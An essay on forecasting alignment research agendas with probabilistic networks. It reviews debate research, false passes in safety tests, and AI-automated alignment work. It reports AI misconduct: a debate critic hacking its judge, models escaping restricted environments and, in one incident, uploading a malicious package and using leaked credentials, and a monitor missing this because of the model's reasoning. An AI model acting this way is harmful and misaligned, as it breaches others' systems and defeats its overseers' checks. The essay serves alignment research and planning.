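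The data closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. A conjecture therefore has a 50 per cent chance of still being open after a century, and its chance of being resolved in the next year doesn't depend on its age. The chance of resolution is about 3.4 per cent over five years and 6.7 per cent over ten. The example agenda, by comparison, has a 35.5 per cent chance of success within five years.

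This doesn't show that the agenda's forecast is ten times too high. AI Impacts warns that its results are probably biased in various ways and apply only to conjectures people remember as notable. Problems solved in a month rarely become famous, so the list probably overrepresents difficult ones. A mathematical conjecture also usually needs an exact answer, whereas a detector can pass its test while missing four of 20 hidden aims. On the other hand, people who write an alignment agenda have usually chosen a problem they think they can solve, and they may be wrong about that.

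A more relevant rate would come from dated lists of open problems in machine learning or computer security, including problems that researchers later abandoned. The planner should choose the list before looking at the results, since it would be easy to find one that supports almost any forecast. Even a good list would give only an average for its problems, so a funder couldn't use it to judge whether A is more promising than B, or whether a new test result should change the plan.

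Recent progress in AI has also made past rates of solving mathematical problems a less reliable guide to future rates. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further mathematical advances by its then-unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three more of the unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models were dramatically changing mathematical research. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved a problem at the first attempt after the mathematician Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time on it.

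If AI let mathematicians resolve conjectures three times as fast, the half-life of a conjecture would fall from 100 years to about 33, and the chance of resolving it within ten years would rise from 6.7 to about 19 per cent. A tenfold speedup would raise that chance to 50 per cent. The record up to 2020 provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

The recent successes don't give a rate either, since a rate also requires the number of attempts. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Terence Tao said that AI models were very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", and that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures. Models have improved since then, but we still can't calculate their success rate without counting the failures. If the models solve the easiest problems on a list first, their early rate will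 also overstate how quickly they can solve the rest.

Some of the successes may be corrections to the record of which problems were open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, most of the early help with Erdős problems was a kind of literature search, although in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Finding that someone had already solved a supposedly open problem doesn't show that AI can solve new problems faster.

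AI might speed up alignment research by less than it speeds up mathematics. A computer or a few experts can often check a proof without running an experiment, whereas the team in the example agenda has to train test models and wait for the results. But AI could also suggest new approaches or run many of those experiments itself. A planner using an old rate should therefore recalculate with a faster one and check whether the decision would change. If a funder would support any agenda with at least a 10 per cent chance of success within ten years, the original rate for mathematical conjectures gives 6.7 per cent, which is too low, but a rate 1.6 times as fast would be enough.

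## A retrospective test on the debate agenda

The unlisted routes in the previous section were hypothetical. To see what a team might leave out in practice, a planner can take an agenda with several years of history, reconstruct the network its early papers would have supported, and compare it with what happened later. AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can decide correctly, is a good candidate because its researchers have published their worries and open problems since 2018.

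### How debate would work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each copy for winning. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's first answer.

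Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One copy, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point on which the debaters still disagree, not everything about both places. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

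For debate to succeed, the judge would have to be right most of the time, honesty would have to be the best way to win, and training would have to produce honest debaters that stay honest as training continues. The trained models would also have to be about as capable as models trained without safety measures, because otherwise developers might not use the method.

The theoretical case for debate came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time or memory they need. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong. Bob, her opponent, picks a half she miscounted, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving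 and colleagues showed that debate can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The liar had to name a false digit in advance; without this rule, the honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the six-pixel games. The debaters chose their moves by searching through possible games, so the experiment didn't test whether training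 would find the honest strategy.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions. The researchers changed the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to cheat. Some debaters were evasive, so the researchers introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. Others used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate had to play the copy. Online workers were careless judges, so the researchers admitted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to make sure that the debate problems were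 too hard for them.

The researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake neither side can locate. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of smaller primes nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could do so for every X could factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about any long honest argument.

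Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this particular trick, but they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. They also described a method in formal logic that splits a false claim into two, exactly one of which is false, and then splits those claims in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true. Checking every claim would expose the lie, but debate was meant to make that unnecessary.

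This was an obstacle to the whole agenda, because it meant that a lie could be much easier to tell than to refute. According to Barnes and Christiano, Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best moves in a debate might take too much computation to find. The new discovery was that people could often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language.

### Repairs to the theory

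*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, a problem left open in the 2018 proposal.

Doubly-efficient debate solves the problem by covering fewer questions. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that writes software, which would have to document how and why every part of its program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument a human can follow may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own computation is short.

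Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the original's step-by-step narrowing but no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If she has hidden a mistake so well that neither of them can find it, she can't reliably tell whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low, so on average she gains nothing by lying. The protocol requires Bob to have computing power comparable to Alice's.

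An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument based on several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a proof with 20 essential steps isn't, because small doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole, as in a milestone chain. When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her conclusion even if it is true.

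*Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post about the protocol, left two main questions open: whether stable arguments exist when there is little independent evidence, and when people can find such evidence in practice. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. She had wanted a way to distinguish honest but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both. The protocol is therefore better seen as a new approach to a limited set of questions than as a complete repair of the original approach.

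The first version of the main theorem also contained an error, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it. The same three and Brown-Cohen then published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 do, he might have to check all 50 to expose her, so the rules let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to a single error. Under the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average.

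Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can handle these problems substantially more efficiently than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, consulting it but assuming nothing about it. Further progress will therefore need assumptions about how people judge.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes how debate might fit into a complete argument that an AI system is safe. It considers a system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate means that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. Two of these claims concern what happens after training, which no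 debate protocol can settle by itself. The sketch also lists the open problems researchers would have to solve to make the argument convincing.

### Experiments with human and model judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments and describes their results as mixed until at least 2024. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate between humans did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported positive results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues, in a study before their 2026 paper, had more mixed results when the debaters and judge had the same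 information.

These studies tested debate as an aid to judges, but the original proposal was to use it for training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first training run that made judges more accurate, after a 2023 attempt by Radhakrishnan showed no significant gain.

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues came closer to the original plan. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique by a second copy of the model. This copy earned more reward the less the judge believed the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

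In the baseline, the judge rated the solutions more and more favourably, but their accuracy peaked early and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline, and stayed there. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. A gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

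The critic, however, did not argue honestly. In a post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs it hacked the judge so successfully that accuracy collapsed, and the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit may also prevent useful criticism. In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also found that solutions improved while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

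Other work from 2026 suggests that how well debate works depends heavily on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested code, logic and mathematics problems. They found that debate improved on consultancy, in which one model argues its case without an opponent, only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed beforehand, so that it doesn't credit debate with answers they already knew. If the finding in its title is general, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how well debate would work with people. The finding would also be a problem for developers who plan to use weaker models as judges because people are too slow.

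*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a way to compare protocols before training, using less compute. The method generates several attempts and keeps the best. Accuracy rose by 20 to 40 per cent with ten attempts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game itself, and they present their paper as a study of misaligned incentives.

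### The network at three dates

The following networks are reconstructions from a few published documents, since nobody drew them at the time. They include a branch only if a document from that date names the outcome or a response to it. This rule reduces hindsight bias, but later events may still look more foreseeable than they were. The researchers presumably also discussed possibilities that they didn't publish. The tables omit probabilities because any figure would be a guess made after the event.

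The 2018 network starts from the published proposal. Lines of work on human judges, theory and training leave the first node, and all three have to succeed.

| Node | Branch listed in 2018 | Where it leads | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debates | Judges can tell who is right | Debates between trained models | Mixed results, 2022–26 |
| Human debates | Judges are biased or careless | Select, instruct or combine judges, then try again | Yes: screening of judges, 2020 |
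| Theory | A protocol covers systems that behave at random | Debate applies to more systems | Yes: doubly-efficient debate, 2023 |
| Theory | Debaters have limited computing power | Not stated | Partly: obfuscated arguments, 2020 |
| Training | Honest play wins and lasts | Combine debate with other safety methods | Partly: better solutions but dishonest critics, 2026 |
| Training | Debaters alternate between honesty and lying | Train against earlier versions | None described above |
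| Training | Debaters manipulate the judge | Keep statements short and let the opponent object | Yes: hacking by critics and word limits, 2026 |
| Training | Debate makes models weaker | Developers may not use it | None described above |
| Any of these | Debate fails | Amplification, or an approach nobody has proposed | None described above |

Amplification, the alternative in the last row, trains a model to answer hard questions by having a person break them into easier ones. It would have been a poor fallback for this obstacle, since Barnes and Christiano believed that obfuscated arguments might limit it too. The two approaches therefore shared a weakness, as A and B do when they share an assumption.

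By early 2021, the project had reached a node that wasn't in the first drawing, where debate worked better under the new rules but couldn't handle obfuscated arguments. The training branches remained, and the following branches started from the new node.

| Branch listed by 2021 | Where it leads | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only arguments short enough to check in full | Debate covers fewer questions | Yes: doubly-efficient debate, 2023 |
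| Trust only arguments that stay correct despite a few flaws | Debate covers fewer questions | Partly: prover-estimator debate, 2025 |
| Tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones | Debate regains its original scope | No; Barnes still listed it as a hope in 2025 |
| Rely on what models learn from data, without a full argument | A different approach, such as "learning the prior" | None described above |
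| Let debaters inspect each other's internal workings | Debaters can present evidence of deception | None described above |

The last branch comes from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The others come from Barnes and Christiano, who had already observed that debaters could write out their proofs in full, given enough computing power to check them. They did not anticipate the central idea of prover-estimator debate, that Bob could state his uncertainty and leave Alice to find fault with it. The branch about learning from data may yet become important, because *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on supervising stronger AI systems.

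The third network dates from the middle of 2025, after the publication of prover-estimator debate and the safety case sketch.

| Node | Branch listed in 2025 | Where it leads | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Stable arguments exist without much independent evidence | Debate covers more questions | None described above |
| Evidence | People can find independent evidence in practice | The protocol is useful for real questions | None described above |
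| Training | Researchers build a training method from the protocol | A test of the theory | Yes: Guan and Hou, 2026 |
| Judges | People make systematic mistakes | Look for protocols that tolerate some of them | Partly: research on biases continues |
| Safety case | All four claims hold | An argument that the system is safe | None described above |

Irving raised the branch about judges in a reply to a comment on the 2025 post, and called it a big issue. It is also the subject of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). The third network omits the error in the main theorem, although an ordinary repair loop would have covered it. It also omits the simpler 2026 protocol and the proof that no protocol can do much better without assumptions about human judgement. Both appeared little more than a year later, so even a recent list written by experts can soon be incomplete.

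### Obstacles were easier to list than repairs

In 2018, Irving and colleagues identified most of the later obstacles in general terms, including biased judges, manipulation and limited computing power. They were less successful at listing repairs. They did suggest keeping statements short, but to prevent a debater from manipulating a human judge, not to restrain an overly forceful critic addressing a language model.

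The most serious obstacle came from "debaters have limited computing power," the only branch in the 2018 table with no stated next step. The first repair appeared in 2023 and the second in 2025, and neither restored the original scope of debate. A planner who left this branch out, or assumed that a few months of theory would resolve it, would have forecast a date that was far too early. Planners can look for such gaps without hindsight by checking which listed worries have no listed response.

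The list for 2021 was better than the first, at least for theory. Barnes and Christiano had found a specific way for debate to fail, which showed them what kinds of argument might survive, and both later protocols rely on one of those kinds. The failed experiment probably improved the list more than further thought at the beginning would have. But it took about two years of work, so a funder deciding in 2018 could not have used the better list.

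The goal also changed. The 2018 proposal aimed to get honest answers far beyond what the judge could work out alone. The safety case accepts some errors, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton now see the main benefit of debate as preventing the misalignment that can result when training rewards mistakes. The agenda has made measurable progress toward preventing this misalignment but has not yet achieved the 2018 goal. A planner in 2018 who confused the two goals would have estimated the wrong date for either one, even with a complete list of routes.

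Debate may also be an unusually favourable case. Its researchers write publicly about their open problems, and several stayed with the agenda for years. An agenda with less careful documents would probably have produced a shorter list. Agendas that ended at their first serious obstacle are harder to study, because nobody went on to publish the repairs that their early lists might have missed.

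## What the network can and cannot represent in alignment research

When Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model on competition mathematics, they knew the correct answers, so they could tell when the model was fooling its judge. A team testing a detector of hidden aims on the most capable models can plant aims and see whether the detector finds them, but it doesn't know what other aims the models have. The team could therefore declare success with a method that doesn't work.

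### Solutions that only appear to work

In the example agenda so far, every method that passes the test at scale counts as a success. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of the methods reaching the test are sound and all of these pass, but a quarter of the flawed ones pass too. A method reaches the test with probability 0.625, so the chance of declaring success rises from 0.375 to 0.625 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.4375. The chance of having a sound method is still 0.375. The other 0.0625 is the chance of a false success, which means one in seven declared successes would be false.

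GERT can represent this by giving the test three outcomes instead of two.

| Result of the test at scale | Probability | End state |
|---|---|---|
| A sound method passes | 0.6 | True success |
| A flawed method passes | 0.1 | False success |
| A flawed method fails | 0.3 | Abandonment |

In a simulation, the soundness of the method is another hidden fact, like whether A is workable. The planner can then report both the chance of declared success and the chance of true success by each date, such as 0.294 and 0.252 by month 36.

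The team also has to ask its experts whether their 0.6 is the chance that a method is sound or the chance that it passes. If it is the chance of passing, and a quarter of flawed methods pass, then only 47 per cent of the methods are sound. The chance of true success falls to 0.292, and two in nine declared successes are false.

How far a pass can be trusted depends on both the test and the fraction of tested methods that are sound. The table shows the percentage of declared successes that are false.

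| Share of tested methods that are sound | 5% of flawed methods pass | 25% pass | 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% | 7% | 27% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 67% |

Part of the false-pass rate is easy to calculate. The agenda's test requires a detector to find at least 16 of 20 planted aims. A detector that finds only 70 per cent of such aims in the long run would still pass by luck about 24 per cent of the time. With 100 planted aims and a threshold of 80, the same detector would pass less than 2 per cent of the time.

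Retesting lets more flawed methods pass by chance. If the team could adjust and retest a failed method up to twice more, and a flawed method had an independent one-in-four chance of passing each test, 58 per cent of flawed methods would eventually pass. The chance of declared success would rise to 0.52, with no increase in the number of sound methods. A planner who adds a loop from the test back to development should therefore ask whether the repairs fix the flaw or only give the method another chance to pass.

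A larger test doesn't reduce the part of the false-pass rate that comes from planted aims differing from the aims that matter. That part is much harder to estimate, because the evidence comes from weaker systems or from artificial cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audits that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carries out before a release. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But an audit that missed half of all saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight, and these models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

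AuditBench, which Anthropic released for testing auditing methods, contains 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. If a method missed 14 of them, its miss rate would probably be between 15 and 38 per cent on similar models, but could be very different on far more capable ones. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones. Some behaviour may also appear only in work that lasts for weeks, which a model limited to shorter tasks can't do. The UK AI Security Institute considers it significantly harder to test whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to test what it can do.

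A false pass has already occurred. Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A planner estimating the false-pass rate beforehand would have had no record to predict this gap from.

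A second check can have the same weakness as the first. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about half of them when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

If two independent tests each pass a quarter of flawed methods, one flawed method in sixteen passes both, and one in 25 declared successes is false. If both tests miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing and the share of false successes stays at one in seven. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a whole body of research. If ten papers all indicate that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own objective, but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models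 behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

Outside testers may notice things that the developer's own staff miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This suggests that a separate team should run the agenda's final test, but we can't estimate from it how many flaws that team would also miss.

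Leaving out the false-success branch gives it a probability of zero. It is better to try several values, as in the second table, and see whether the decision changes, even though some planners will object that the model already has too many invented numbers. A funder who would reject an agenda if a quarter of its declared successes were false should worry about any test that might pass half of the flawed methods.

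### When a failure rules out another attempt

After a false success, developers start using the flawed method and may discover the flaw later. If they can still correct it, the planner can draw a branch from false success back to approach A. Like any other loop, this branch assumes that someone will be able to make another attempt.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a serious mistake with artificial superintelligence (ASI) may leave nobody to correct it. A page on the book's website, *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, explains this with an example from astronomy. For centuries, scholars believed that the Sun went round the Earth, and most rejected Copernicus's alternative until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. Scientists often hold on to a wrong theory until the evidence forces them to change their minds.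 With ASI, that evidence could be a disaster that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity could probably solve the alignment problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But they think that if researchers couldn't watch an AI become radically smarter a few times and learn from the results, they would very likely settle on a wrong answer even after three hundred years. This conflicts with the loop in a GERT network, where more time always means more attempts.

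*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes another part of the book's online material, according to which developers have to align an AI *before* it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and the alignment has to hold *after* it has that power. The method therefore has to work in conditions where nobody has been able to test it.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. It lost contact with Earth after 11 months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers' extensive experience with rockets didn't prevent a fault that developed slowly in conditions they couldn't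 fully reproduce on Earth.

The comments on *Irretrievability* distinguish deadlines from critical tries. An asteroid heading for Earth sets a deadline, but if there is time, people can try to deflect it, see what happened and try again. A critical try is an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. A planner can represent a deadline by stopping every run at a certain date, but a critical try needs its own branch to an end state for irreversible failure. That branch can end a run at any time, even if the run is ahead of schedule.

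### How much the earlier corrections help

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies to the book. It summarises the case for pessimism as the claim that developers will train AI systems on easily graded tasks and in situations where the systems can't cause a disaster, but the systems will later become much more intelligent and have many more ways to act. The post calls this argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim, and says that Paul Christiano, Joe Carlsmith and others had already made most of its points.

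Some of those points appear in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are competent at it, which would give researchers some chances to correct them. Carlsmith points out that researchers can still learn from failures that don't destroy humanity.

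Several commenters reply that Yudkowsky accepts that earlier failures will teach researchers something, but doubts they will teach them enough. Another commenter therefore describes the dispute as being about how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones.

Suppose the first of ten successive AI models has a 0.2 chance of a serious alignment flaw, and people can survive and correct a flaw in any model except the tenth. If they learn nothing along the way, the chance of irreversible failure is also 0.2. If each model's chance of a flaw is a fifth lower than the previous one's, the chance of irreversible failure is only 0.027. But if the tenth model is so different that none of the lessons apply, the chance is 0.2 again, or higher if the problem has become harder. The first nine models could have the same record in the last two cases, so a planner can't tell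 from that record which case is true.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* makes a similar argument about the present. Researchers working on current products can run an experiment and observe the result, whereas some experiments on superintelligence would require a good theory first. The post warns that mistaking one kind of progress for the other gives people a false sense of security. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is more hopeful, claiming that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection is more important than prevention. If that is right, even some failures at the highest level could lead back to another attempt.

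Anthropic's investigation provides some evidence on repeated correction. Its researchers tested eight models in simulated versions of the incidents. The figures are the percentages of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action during a cybersecurity exercise, or tried to escape its restricted environment during other coding work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
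| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, which supports the view that developers can correct one model's failures in the next. But the two newer models did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 on severely harmful actions. The improvement in escape attempts is more consistent, although Mythos 5 interrupted that trend too. A planner extrapolating from the models before Mythos 5 would not have predicted 82 per cent.

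These results are also hard to apply outside the simulation. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in real use. It has since made these scenarios standard in its pre-release testing, but it could do so only because the original failures left it free to investigate and train new models.

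Lawfare's review of the book considers its central thesis unproven and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In a network, the difficulty of alignment and the events before that system exists affect how likely a flaw is to be present when it matters most. Whether a misaligned AI would succeed affects whether that flaw leads to irreversible failure or another attempt.

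Drawing these questions in a network can't settle them, but it may affect the team's policy. Suppose the example agenda adds a second, independent test that takes another six months and passes every sound method and a quarter of flawed ones. The chance of true success by month 36 falls from 0.252 to 0.180, because fewer runs finish in time, while the chance of an eventual false success falls from 0.0625 to 0.016. The delay could easily be worthwhile if a false success could be irreversible, but it might not be if a false success only meant more repairs.

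### Research done by AI

AI systems can already do part of the work in an alignment agenda. If they halved every duration in the example agenda, the chance of success by month 36 would rise from 0.252 to 0.367. The eventual chance would stay at 0.375, since it doesn't depend on the durations. Only better odds at some step or a new route can raise that eventual chance.

Better odds early in the network can also raise the ceiling only so far. If AI raised A's chance of working from 0.3 to 0.45 per attempt and halved the chance of a dead end to 0.15, the ceiling would rise to 0.4875. Even if a method reached the test at scale in every run, the ceiling would be only 0.6 unless more of the methods were sound. How much AI can raise the ceiling therefore depends on which parts of the network it can improve.

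In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round safety rules. Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes and received scores on several benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could see each other's results but not the benchmark questions.

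For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never used. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that automated research can make solving a well-defined problem more likely as well as faster. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so a team that gave AI agents a single test could quickly get a false success.

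The comparison with people is less clear. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 researchers experienced in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours them even if some of the differences are noise. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so AI could still make repeated attempts much cheaper.

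In another experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is encouraging for the plan of using each AI to help align its successor. But the 65 per cent isn't an independent test, because Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to improve its training data. The early version had also already received some training with alignment-relevant data.

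On flattery and power-seeking, the agents seem to improve known routes much more than they add new ones. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power-seeking, 95 per cent used the same general kind of training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this to the dominant methods in the literature. Adding an AI judge that accepted only novel proposals led to more unusual methods. In the later conversation tests, the novel method for power-seeking did much better, but the one for flattery did worse. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference.

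### Agents on open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original researchers to grade the results. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the AI model and a separate computing budget. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, but the researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

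The agents began with reasonable ideas but rejected them after small, weak experiments. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, made almost all the same mistakes on one of the papers.

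In the example agenda, impatient agents would treat a repairable failure of A as proof that A cannot work. Suppose agents did all the work in half the time, but the chance of a repairable failure fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and the chance of giving up on A rose from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance of success by month 36 would rise from 0.252 to 0.300, but the chance of eventual success would fall from 0.375 to 0.300. Impatient agents could therefore help a team with a near deadline but harm one with plenty of time.

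Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the results. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. Their results don't contradict those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner, because in that experiment people had already chosen the problem and the measures of success. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an idea.

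*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a more recent study of benchmark creation, similarly finds that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also reports that current agents can't reliably find where a research agent has exploited a flaw in its task instead of doing what people wanted. This could limit how much a team can rely on AI to check AI.

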